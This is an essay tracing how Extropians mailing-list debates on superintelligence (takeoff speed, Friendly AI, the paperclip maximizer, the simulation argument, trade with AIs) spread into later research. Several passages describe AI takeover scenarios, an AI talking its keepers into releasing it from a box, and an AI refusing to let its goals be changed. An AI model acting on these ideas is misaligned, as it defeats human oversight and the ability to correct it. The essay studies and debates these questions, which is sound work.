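Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the best versions secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counted at most three times in human history when this had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

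He thought that a project which cut itself off in this way would fall behind. Most of what any firm knows comes from other firms, through trade, copying and hiring. An AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, which many teams would gather and share. Growth might become very fast, but the whole economy would grow together, with no one project far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky replied that every earlier improvement had left the human brain unchanged. Writing and science gave people better tools for thinking, but the same kind of brain still used them. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the thing that does the improving. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet chimpanzees can't build rockets, so a few changes in design can apparently make an enormous difference. A project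 that found such changes first might need only a short lead, and it could do its own research instead of trading for other people's.

Hanson and Yudkowsky tested these views on the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. His team had built computer tools for its own use, hoping to become better at building tools. Hanson treated this as a real attempt at UberTool that had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback was too weak because Engelbart's tools had not changed his researchers' brains. But that answer could be used to excuse every past failure, since nobody has ever been able to redesign the mind doing the work. Hanson's example, in turn, cannot show what would happen if somebody could.

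In 1998 Hanson had asked how fast the world economy would grow, but by 2008 the main question was whether the growth would happen inside one project. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much better at thinking a mind gets by using its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky conceded that people had made very little attempt to treat the idea formally. The report was the kind of analysis Hanson had asked for fifteen years earlier, although Yudkowsky's own institute published it.

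In his 2003 paper, Bostrom describes the possibility that an AI could go from roughly human level to superintelligence in "a matter of days rather than years", citing Vinge's essay and the 1998 discussion. He thought the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its goal. By the time of the 1998 debate, he was already defending a similar idea, his "singleton thesis". A singleton is a world with a single decision-maker at the top. At the end of the debate, another participant, Mitchell Porter, flipped a coin to settle the matter and announced that the thesis was correct.

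### What an AI should want

People were discussing the control of AI in the first weeks of the public archive. The 1996 subject lines that Atkins copied include "Controlling AI" and "AI at all costs". But they show only what people were worried about, and the test requires an argument that a particular person later restated, so Yudkowsky's posts of 1999 and 2000 are a better place to start.

The idea of choosing an AI's aims is also older than the list. *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes a passage from 1959 in which Good described machines that design better machines. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

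In March 1999 Yudkowsky was not convinced that anyone needed to give superintelligences an aim. In a discussion of who could safely be uploaded, he told Lee Daniel Crocker that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were superintelligent enough to have reached the same truth, whatever ideas they had started with. If every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up with the same goals, it hardly matters which goals the programmers choose. He allowed that superintelligences might be sensitive to their starting conditions.

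Yudkowsky had even less faith in rules. Bryan Moss, replying a day later, quoted him as writing that even a nearly absolute injunction, apparently one against wiping out humanity, "dissolves under the influence of superintelligence". A year later, in his argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky said that even simple planning programs avoid subgoals (steps towards a goal) that interfere with their supergoals (what they ultimately want). On this view, almost everything depends on the supergoal. An AI whose supergoal is to cure a disease, for example, may set out to buy a laboratory, but it will drop the plan if the laboratory turns out to be useless.

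A person trying to restrain an AI has to think of every way around the restraint, while the AI, which is assumed to be much smarter, has to find only one. If the restraint is a rule in its code, the AI may also be able to rewrite it. Locking the AI in a computer doesn't clearly help, since it could talk its keepers into letting it out. Bostrom called Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment "preliminary experimental evidence" for this. The result was not reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because we can learn little about what a superintelligence could do from one person playing an AI for an evening.

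Bostrom argued in his paper that an AI that wants people to do well would not choose to give up that goal. Suppose an AI's top goal is X and it is considering whether to turn itself into something that wants Y. It would judge the change by its present goal and reject it, because if it wanted Y, it would do less to bring about X. He compared such an AI to a true friend, who would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. He admitted that the reasoning may not apply to humans, who have competing desires and perhaps no top goal. He thought it would apply to an AI with a clearly identified top goal, and he took this as a reason to build AIs with one.

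The same argument makes mistakes very costly, since an AI with a bad goal would protect that too.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's. By then he was treating benevolence as something programmers had to design. He had been developing these ideas on the Extropians list and now had an institute to publish them, so the argument had clearly moved to a new forum.

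Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addressed what a benevolent AI should do when people disagree or want things that are bad for them. It proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agree. Bostrom had suggested a year earlier that people could ask a superintelligence how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time, with better memory and intelligence. The two proposals are similar enough to suggest a common source, but the similarity doesn't show that either man took the idea from the other.

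Bill Hibbard preferred to train an AI to want human happiness, using examples of happy people. In the draft he shared on SL4 in 2006, Yudkowsky objected that a network shown many smiling faces might learn to value smiles instead of happiness, and fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. In the argument that followed, Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some other, unspecified algorithm that lacked the flaw. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. They seem to have been stuck on who had the burden of proof, since Hibbard had not shown how to avoid the problem and Yudkowsky could not show that every possible method would have it.

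Yudkowsky explained to a wider audience why human values are hard to specify, in blog posts that he later moved to LessWrong. In one, he imagined an AI that had learned every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Debate on the list had been about how to keep an AI under control, but on LessWrong it shifted to how to describe human values without leaving something out. The subject also reached academic publishing. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook, discussed how to ensure that AIs smarter than humans use their intelligence for good.

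### The paperclip example

The best-known example of a badly chosen goal is an AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* describes how such an AI might behave. At about human level, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. It would then improve its own intelligence, because a smarter AI can make more paperclips. It would never revise its goal, since that would mean fewer paperclips. In Bostrom's version, it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, using up what people need to stay alive without being hostile to them.

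Paperclips suit the example because nobody has strong feelings about them. If the AI were curing cancer, readers would wonder whether the goal was worth the harm. The example shows that a mind can be very good at getting what it wants and still want something worthless, but not that a real AI would have such a simple goal. It also assumes that nobody else is strong enough to stop the AI, so it depends on the argument about takeoff.

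The list post that people usually cite as the source of the paperclip example is Yudkowsky's from 11 March 2003. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have certain other qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to us only because we have full moral equipment ourselves. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain how an AI would come to have that goal.

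Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer. The list post came first in public, but only by a few months, and Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it. He cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and on the AI box, but cited no one for the paperclip example. LessWrong's page originally credited Bostrom, later credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then credited Yudkowsky on the Extropians list.

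A third candidate appeared in January 2026, when several old list members met online. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said, more than twenty years after the fact, that he might have originated the example. The March post is only the earliest known use, and quite possibly none of them remembers correctly. All three belonged to the same small circle, where one person could easily make a joke about office supplies and another repeat it.

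Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the paperclip example means. Bostrom wrote that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing an AI's goal system, so that the AI pursues the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he intended a different lesson, in which people try to give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. He now prefers to talk about tiny molecular squiggles instead of paperclips. AI researchers call the first problem an outer alignment failure and the second an inner alignment failure.

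The March 2003 post fits either reading. By February 2004 Yudkowsky was using the example on SL4 in an argument with Keith Henson, who suggested that the AI might think about what paperclips are for and branch out into report covers. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips. He added that anyone who wants something besides paperclips shouldn't build a paperclip optimiser. That remark sounds more like Bostrom's lesson than the later one, though he made it in passing in an email about something else.

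Yudkowsky plainly carried the example from the Extropians list to SL4. Whether it also travelled from the list to Bostrom's paper is unproven.

### Extinction and the simulation argument

"The Great Filter", Hanson's argument about the apparent absence of other civilisations, appears among the list's 1996 subject lines. Hanson restated the argument in a 1998 essay. It reached the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* through that essay, which Bostrom cited in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*.

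Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. This definition covers more than extinction. It would include a world government that let people survive but never allowed further progress, or a single upload that improved itself and took over. He sorted the possibilities into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He also argued that people can't deal with such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

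This way of thinking led Bostrom to some uncomfortable advice in his 2003 paper. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If they develop advanced nanotechnology first, they have to survive both it and superintelligence, but a friendly superintelligence developed first could help them with nanotechnology. In practice, taking great care slows the work, and he gave no rule for weighing care against speed. A thread called "No nanotech before AI" had appeared on the list in August 2000, but this too is only a resemblance and doesn't show that the thread influenced him.

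Moravec had asked in 1992 whether we might be living in a simulation. Bostrom's paper on the subject, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, came out in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. It turned the question into a calculation. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that survive long enough to have vast computing power, *q* the share of those that choose to simulate their ancestors, and *n* the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as the original history did, the share of all such people who are simulated is:

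*pqn* / (*pqn* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred survives (*p*), one in ten of the survivors is interested in running simulations (*q*), and each of those runs a million (*n*), then *pqn* is 1,000, and about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. The share stays high unless *p* or *q* is extremely small. Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that can run them do, or we are almost certainly in one.

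To show that *n* could be large, Bostrom used an estimate of computing power from a manuscript on Matrioshka brains by Bradbury, who had left the list by email but came back for simulation threads. The evidence that the argument moved from the list is thin, because Bostrom cited the manuscript rather than a list discussion. His first draft dates from 2001, the same year that Bradbury mentioned those threads, so the paper may have started the list discussion rather than the reverse. Unlike extinction risk, the simulation argument does not pass the test on present evidence.

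Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Sandberg worked there and Hanson was an associate. There they could spend their working hours on questions they had earlier discussed in their spare time on the Extropians list.

### Copies of oneself

The simulation argument relies on the principle that people should reason as if they could be anyone with experiences like their own. Dai objected to a stronger principle, the self-sampling assumption, in the post he sent to both the Extropians list and the everything-list in June 2002. He withdrew the objection two weeks later but continued to think about copies.

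Members of the SL4 list were discussing a related problem by February 2004. Henson imagined two copies of an AI in galaxies that are about to collide. Each must decide which way to move its own galaxy, but they are too far apart to consult each other. They might behave like two people on a pavement who keep stepping into each other's path. Yudkowsky's solution was for both copies to store the same simple "reference mind" and give it only the information that both are bound to have. Because the reference minds and their inputs are identical, both produce the same plan. To coordinate perfectly, each copy may have to ignore some of what it knows when forming the plan, but it then uses its local knowledge to carry out its part.

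Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong in August 2009. The theory, which people came to call updateless decision theory, can be illustrated with two identical copies of a person in identical rooms. Each can keep a dollar or give the other copy three dollars. Keeping the dollar leaves a copy one dollar better off whatever the other does, so by a standard argument each should keep it. But both copies reason the same way from the same information, so they will reach the same decision. Each ends up with three dollars if they both give, compared with one if they both keep.

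Dai proposed treating your decision as the output of a computation that may be running in many places. You consider what would happen in all of them for each possible answer the computation could give, and choose the answer with the best overall result. You no longer have to work out the chance that you are a particular copy. Because your preferences concern how whole worlds turn out, you may also prefer your copies to have different experiences, the issue that had worried Dai about the self-sampling assumption in 2002.

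The method can tell someone to give up money in front of them because of what would have happened in a world they now know isn't the real one, and some people consider this a good reason to reject it. It also requires an account of what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it doesn't in fact give, and Dai did not have a complete one.

The theory is firmly linked to the older discussions. In another LessWrong post, in September 2009, Dai wrote that puzzles about reasoning as one observer among many had originally led him to it. He had started by asking what such an observer should believe and ended up asking what it should do. Yudkowsky's two reference minds look like an early version of the same idea, but Dai credited the puzzles, so the similarity doesn't establish that Yudkowsky influenced him.

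### Why these arguments travelled

Someone kept working on each of these arguments for years, which mattered because a list thread usually ended when its participants got bored. Hanson complained in 1998 that many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what the change would be or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress. He and Yudkowsky were still criticising each other's views in 2011.

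Institutions helped by giving people time and a place to publish. Yudkowsky had SIAI, Bostrom had the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson had a tenured job. Dai had no institute, but he had two forums full of people who would read and answer technical posts. That he developed his theory this way suggests that a good enough forum can provide some of what an institution does, at least for a problem that needs no funding.

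The arguments also made sense outside the conversations in which they began. A reader can follow the simulation formula or the story of UberTool without having read the earlier posts, but most list posts need that context. Sullivan, for example, asked why feedback in chip design should lead to explosive growth when it had so far led only to exponential growth. Yudkowsky took up a very similar question in his 2013 report. But Sullivan had asked it in the last line of a reply to a reply, and there is no way to know whether anyone got it from him.

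## Arguments about superintelligence that stayed or faded

Few arguments on the Extropians list had someone like Hanson or Dai to keep working on them for years. The others could continue on extropy-chat, where few outsiders would notice them, or turn up elsewhere with little connection to superintelligence, or people could drop them. Four arguments from the old list are useful examples: that trade and law would restrain superintelligences, that people could enhance themselves fast enough to keep pace with machines, that a mind could grow to the size of a planet or a star, and that it matters whether nanotechnology or AI comes first.

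### Trading with superintelligences

In August 1999 Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, told the list that superintelligences that wanted to control the hardware they ran on would multiply and "others will become food". He thought it took religious faith to expect them to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms. Sandberg asked him about the law of comparative advantage. After three other members explained the law, Sandberg admitted in *SI Comparative Advantage* that he was not very good at economics yet, but concluded that it makes sense to have even "lesser" creatures in an economy.

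A later post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives a worked example. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far more efficient at both. Both still gain if the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

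By the same figures, though, the AI could make 500 videos with the person's 10,000 joules. If it can take the energy, it has no reason to trade two hamburgers for one video. Yudkowsky raised this objection to relying on comparative advantage in an essay quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. He pointed out that the law doesn't imply Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because it compares trading with not trading, rather than with theft.

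Yudkowsky had once been more hopeful about voluntary exchange. In a message of 4 February 1997, he defended outlawing coercion so that nobody could force anyone into a losing trade. He argued that someone who raised their share of the world's wealth from 1% to 2% would need to enlarge the total by only about 1% to leave everyone else no worse off. He added that anyone known to be planning theft would invite a pre-emptive strike. That threat gives people of similar strength a good reason to respect each other's property, but a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from a strike.

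*Singularity Mind-Benders* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted in January, presents a puzzle in which people refuse to create a superintelligence because it would want their atoms. The superintelligence would gain by promising them a quadrillionth of its computing power, on which they could live in a simulated world, in return for being created. But people can't make the deal until they have created it, and by then they have no way to enforce it. Brown (1999), another subscriber, replied the next day that if the superintelligence's own life was meaningless too, it had no reason to take people apart. This argument applies to an AI that thinks nothing matters, but not to one that needs atoms to get something it wants.

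Other members hoped that concern for reputation would make superintelligences behave well. In February 1999 the message *Moral behavior of SIs* proposed raising superintelligences through simulated evolution, so that they would have an instinct to cooperate from the start. The idea came from research on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other party's last move. The writer compared the instinct to people's knowledge that if they kill a neighbour, his friends and family will probably kill them. Tit-for-tat works because both sides can retaliate, so an AI that learned it among equals might learn to cooperate only with equals.

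The strongest case for trade therefore depends on there being many AIs, none of them able to dominate. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence. It consists of people, firms, governments and machines making requests of one another, and no designer gave it a goal. Over thousands of years, people have developed laws and customs that favour dealings from which everyone involved expects to gain. If AIs join this system gradually, with different owners and purposes, most of them can achieve more of their goals by cooperating. Peterson and colleagues would strengthen the system instead of replacing it with one AI whose goals a small team had chosen. They compare searching for the right goals to asking who should rule, and think it better to ask whether there has to be a single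 ruler.

Peterson and colleagues accept that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which seems to ruin the plan, since one AI would then have no rivals. They answer that anybody able to give the first AI a good goal must have some control over it, and could use that control to distribute the technology among many parties. This is ingenious, but someone might know how to choose an AI's goals without knowing how to create a stable balance of power among AIs. The plan also requires computers that AIs cannot break into. By their own account, nearly all existing software rests on foundations that nobody can make secure, and very few people want to pay to replace it.

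Competing AIs might leave human property alone if they needed courts to settle disputes with one another and didn't want to weaken those courts. Sudia, in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, expects AIs without bodies to depend heavily on the legal system to secure their rights, and therefore to become model citizens. But this would protect people only if the AIs needed the same courts that people use, because a group can enforce contracts among its own members while taking outsiders' land, as European settlers did.

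Another common objection is that an AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* replies that the big obstacle with ants is communication. If ants could understand the offer, we might put a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for their leaving the house, and an AI could certainly talk to us. Communication would remove one obstacle, but we would still trade with the ants only if the honey cost less than poison.

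Even if AIs obeyed the law, people might have little to sell. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do a few jobs and raise wages by making the remaining human work more productive. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall. Peterson and colleagues concede that people may have little comparative advantage left. They suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, because owners of capital would earn extraordinary returns in such an economy. That would help with poverty, provided the AIs respected the rights.

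People still make this argument, but not all of it began on the list. Yudkowsky carried his doubts about bargaining with a superintelligence from the list into his later essays. The Foresight paper's case for many AIs goes back to Drexler's 1986 remark that AI systems can control AI systems, made five years before the list started.

### Enhancing people to keep pace

Drugs, implants and better software might let people become superintelligent themselves, so they would not have to bargain from weakness. More included this hope in his 1998 revision of the *Extropian Principles*, which looked forward to people "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves".

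Dan Fabulich had argued that people stood no chance of controlling hyper-intelligent robots and would have no say in whether the robots gave them rights. Paul Hughes (1998) replied on 3 May, in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, that the robots would face technologically enhanced humans. By the time anyone built a human-level AI, which he thought Moore's Law made probable within 20 years, people would have smart drugs, wearable computers, implants and software agents. They would also be working together over much better networks, with almost-sentient AIs on their teams. The first hostile AIs would be few, and to become smarter they would have to improve their hardware as well as their code. Hughes asked whether enhanced people could stay ahead until they could upload themselves, after which he thought the war would be moot because both sides would consist of the same technology.

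A subscriber called Warrl replied within three hours that Moore's Law would supply processing power but no software. He wrote that leaving enough computers lying around until radiation happened to program one of them was not an acceptably efficient technique.

Dan Clemmensen's more serious objection was that Hughes had assumed two separate sides. Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to be one person working with one computer through an ordinary mouse and monitor. The person would supply creative direction, so the computer would not initially need to be anywhere near human level. He thought existing hardware might be enough and only some of the software was missing. The pair could then improve the computer so quickly that they would take over the world before a second superintelligence existed. He added that the result might choose to "decouple from its human component", in which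 case the machine would no longer need the person who had joined it to keep pace.

Sandberg disagreed about the speed. By 9 May he and Clemmensen had agreed on names for their positions, and Sandberg approved Clemmensen's summary of the difference:

| | Spike (Clemmensen) | Swell (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few | Much of the research community, or all of society |
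| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

The spike requires a method that makes someone better at thinking in general, so that he quickly finds the next method, and so on. Sandberg thought most methods would improve particular skills instead. Suppose a better interface lets someone program faster, but the next obstacle is a hardware problem that needs nanotechnology. The programmer would have to learn nanotechnology, and it might be quicker to give the interface to people who already knew it. Each advance would then spread to many people before the next one came. But Sandberg noted that an interface might become so personal over time that its owner could not simply give it to somebody else.

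The historical evidence supported the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all helped people think without causing a spike. Clemmensen replied that a spike can happen only once, so the lack of one so far proves nothing. Hanson and Yudkowsky reached much the same impasse over Engelbart ten years later.

In the debate that September, Vinge ranked intelligence amplification joint third among the possibilities, below there being no singularity because people never learned to manage complex software. He thought amplification might develop slowly and then explosively, and could "sneak up on us" from seemingly unrelated research (quoted in Finney et al.).

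Clemmensen's argument moved, but not very far. In January 2002 he wrote on SL4 that he had lost his first paper on the subject, from 1996. Broderick had kept a copy and posted it for him (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*). Yudkowsky came to treat enhancement as a backup plan. In July 2000 he wrote that if nanotechnology arrived before anyone had the code for an AI, there would still be a good chance of setting up "some crude type of biological intelligence enhancement".

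### Computers the size of planets and stars

Sandberg, in his 1999 paper on Jupiter brains, and Bradbury, in his work on Matrioshka brains, asked how large a single thinking machine could become. The answer depends mostly on physics that applies to any design.

A computer around a star can use no more energy than the star gives off, and it must get rid of all that energy as heat. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, so a colder computer can do more computation with the same energy. But if the absolute temperature falls by half, each square metre of its surface radiates only one sixteenth as much heat.

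Take a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, about 300 million kilometres across. Light needs about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, to cross it. To halve the shell's temperature, its builders would have to make its surface sixteen times larger, which makes it four times as wide. It could then erase twice as many bits per second, but a signal would take 67 minutes to cross it. Bradbury's nested shells use the energy more thoroughly, but they do nothing to shorten the delay. (Designs that avoid erasing information could relax the limit on energy.)

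Because of these delays, such a machine might not be one mind. A part of the shell that performed a billion steps a second would finish a trillion of them before a signal arrived from the far side. Bostrom had refused to call corporations superintelligences partly because they were so loosely integrated, and a star-sized computer might have the same problem and be more like a civilisation whose members wrote to each other.

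Matrioshka brains reached the academic literature only as a number in Bostrom's simulation argument, which doesn't depend on whether the computer is a single mind. They also reached fiction. In his comment on Roots of Progress, More recalled that Charlie Stross had credited years of reading the list for the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*. In the novel, machines take planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain. In both cases the idea survived, but without Sandberg and Bradbury's question of how such a mind could work.

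### Nanotechnology or AI first

The thread "No nanotech before AI" began on 11 July 2000, and its last messages are in the August folder. In it, Fabulich (2000) described a race between nanotechnology, AI and uploading that had worried many subscribers. If nanotechnology came first, grey goo (tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch) would kill everyone. If AI came first, the AI would kill everyone, and if uploading came first, the first upload would.

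Fabulich thought the race to beat AI to immortality was an illusion, since "you have to use AI to cross the finish line". People already had cranes and robot arms, he noted, but nobody could drop a pile of steel and concrete on a site and tell robots to build a skyscraper from the blueprints. He argued that a machine that assembled things from single molecules would likewise need AI to direct it. Uploading would need AI too, because it required machines that could take a brain apart and record it.

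Yudkowsky, whose institute was founded that month, suggested that teams of engineers might do the directing, painstakingly assembling each object and watching for errors. He expected materials made this way to cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram at first and to fall tenfold in price every year or so. At that rate, a material that began at a million dollars a gram would take about nine years to reach a dollar a kilo. He thought a gradual arrival was probably good, but worried that even automated production of plain diamond would give a country better fighter jets and, not long after, mass-produced nuclear weapons. Governments might also classify the new computers as military material and keep them from AI researchers, including his own institute.

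This forecast was calmer than the one he had given eighteen months earlier. In January 1999 he had predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive, and that researchers would naively publish what someone needed to turn the Earth into grey goo. Brown had told him then that the Foresight Institute's people took the danger seriously.

Yudkowsky believed nobody had discussed hand-assembled nanotechnology before. Hanson told him within the hour that it was a popular position among nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation. Hanson also found that he and John Clark were using the same word differently. Clark meant small, cheap machines that could make almost anything anywhere, while Hanson meant factories that worked with atomic precision, which people would still have to learn to use. AI clearly matters more to Clark's version.

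In *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Bradbury (2000) doubted that either version needed what people usually called AI. He asked for matter compilers, which would turn a design into instructions for assembling it, along with programs to check designs and a huge library of molecular parts. He repeated an observation that people stop calling something AI once they know how to do it, as had happened with chess. He was more worried about staffing, because diamond-like assembly was forecast for 2010 and the engineers for it would just be starting high school. He very much doubted that thousands of them were planning such a career.

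Finney, as Lorrey quoted him, brought in a test from 1995, when Nick Szabo wagered $100 that nobody would build machines that could copy themselves on a large scale in the next ten years. Given a supply of parts, less than 100 kilograms of machines had to assemble more than 10,000 kilograms of near-duplicates in 60 days, doubling about every nine days. The machines could be any size, so the bet tested automation, the hard part of Fabulich's argument, without requiring anyone to manipulate atoms.

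AI has since advanced much faster than molecular assembly. The 2010 forecast failed. Peterson and colleagues still put the most advanced stage of nanotechnology decades away and considered it less urgent than every other risk in their paper. Fabulich was right to doubt that nanotechnology would come first. But he also claimed that nanotechnology needs AI, and nobody will know whether it does until somebody builds nanotechnology with or without AI's help.

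### AI on extropy-chat

Nobody seems to have counted the AI threads on extropy-chat between 2004 and 2011, so any claim that one of these arguments ended there would be rash. Hibbard and Yudkowsky both posted about AI on the list in 2006, so at least some discussion continued after the best-known writers had other places to publish.

In the first message of the June 2011 archive, *Open Cures @ h+ Magazine*, Reason (2011) recruited volunteers to document life-extension methods that had worked in mice, so that clinics outside the United States could develop them. In the next few messages, members discussed whether somebody had hacked a politician's Twitter account, whether to abolish food stamps, and who had paid for roads in nineteenth-century England. A few hours of messages cannot show what people discussed over eight years, though Sandberg would have recognised the mix of topics.

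In one of those messages, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that England's private roads failed because travellers wouldn't pay the tolls, and that useful economic activity stops wherever people cannot enforce property rights. Applied to superintelligent AI, this argument is the main objection to relying on trade, but Smigrodzki applied it only to roads, inventions and music.

Adrian Tymes, who still reads the list, says its members now discuss self-improving AI. In comments under *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, he says the tone has changed because some predictions have begun to come true, and there are at least "technically qualifying examples" to argue about. He also thinks recent politics now pose a substantial risk to some of the futures members once imagined. The general subject has thus lasted on extropy-chat, even if the particular arguments of 1998 to 2000 have not.

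### The January 2026 discussion

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Peter Voss, who had nearly left the list in 1996, introduced them. The writer of the Mindplex account says he belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp" and watched an edited video because he had missed the live event, so his summary is not a neutral transcript.

The argument for trade came back in a different form. Mindplex's writer reports an unnamed speaker's view that people should coexist with AIs through trade and mutual concessions, because AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves. He argues for much the same thing in his own commentary. Sandberg had argued in 1999 that a superintelligence could profit from dealing with weaker creatures. The emphasis is now on people's inability to control a superintelligence. But an AI that is strong enough to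 free itself may also be able to refuse to trade.

The participants also disagreed about whether many imperfect protections could replace one perfect one. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several layers of safeguards, each with holes in different places, and a "technological immune system" that would include vaccines against biological attacks and "lawyer bots" against dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Max More emphasised the harm of not building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might help. This continued the old extropian argument over central control, though Yudkowsky had once defended outlawing coercion and now wanted two governments to use it.

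Human enhancement came back as an alternative to alignment, the task of giving AIs goals that people can accept. The argument was that if nobody can align a powerful AI, it may be safer for people to improve their own brains or merge with the technology. Yudkowsky was sceptical, but the account does not give his reasons. The obvious difficulty is timing, because researchers would have to enhance people before somebody else built the AI. Hughes had left that question open in 1998.

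Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but added, "We're not aligned." Mindplex's writer found this reassuring because people manage to live with their disagreements. However, they can do so partly because none of them is a thousand times more powerful than the rest.

### Why some arguments faded

Some arguments faded partly because they had no institution behind them. Bradbury had no institute to develop the idea of Matrioshka brains, whereas SIAI existed to work on Friendly AI. The best version of the trade argument came from the Foresight Institute. But having an institution was not enough, because the question of whether nanotechnology should come before AI lost most of its urgency even though nanotechnology was Foresight's own subject.

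Whether an argument had a testable next step seems to have mattered even less. Szabo's bet specified a weight, a deadline and a sum of money, which made it more definite than anything in the argument about takeoff, yet people kept arguing about takeoff. It may have mattered more whether an argument gave people something to do. Someone who believed Yudkowsky about goals could start designing an AI or donate to SIAI, while nobody had to make any decision about a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit.

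Events explain the fate of the nanotechnology question best. They affected the enhancement question differently. People did get the networks, wearable computers and software agents that Hughes had listed, but AI developers got them too, so each new tool helped both human enhancement and AI in the race he described.

Later writers repeated the Extropians' work because the list's archive was neglected. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, read through the old forum and was constantly surprised at how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk people had already covered in 1996. Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who had taken part, remembered the old debates but had moved on to questions they thought mattered more. Newcomers who might have taken up the old questions mostly didn't know where to find them.
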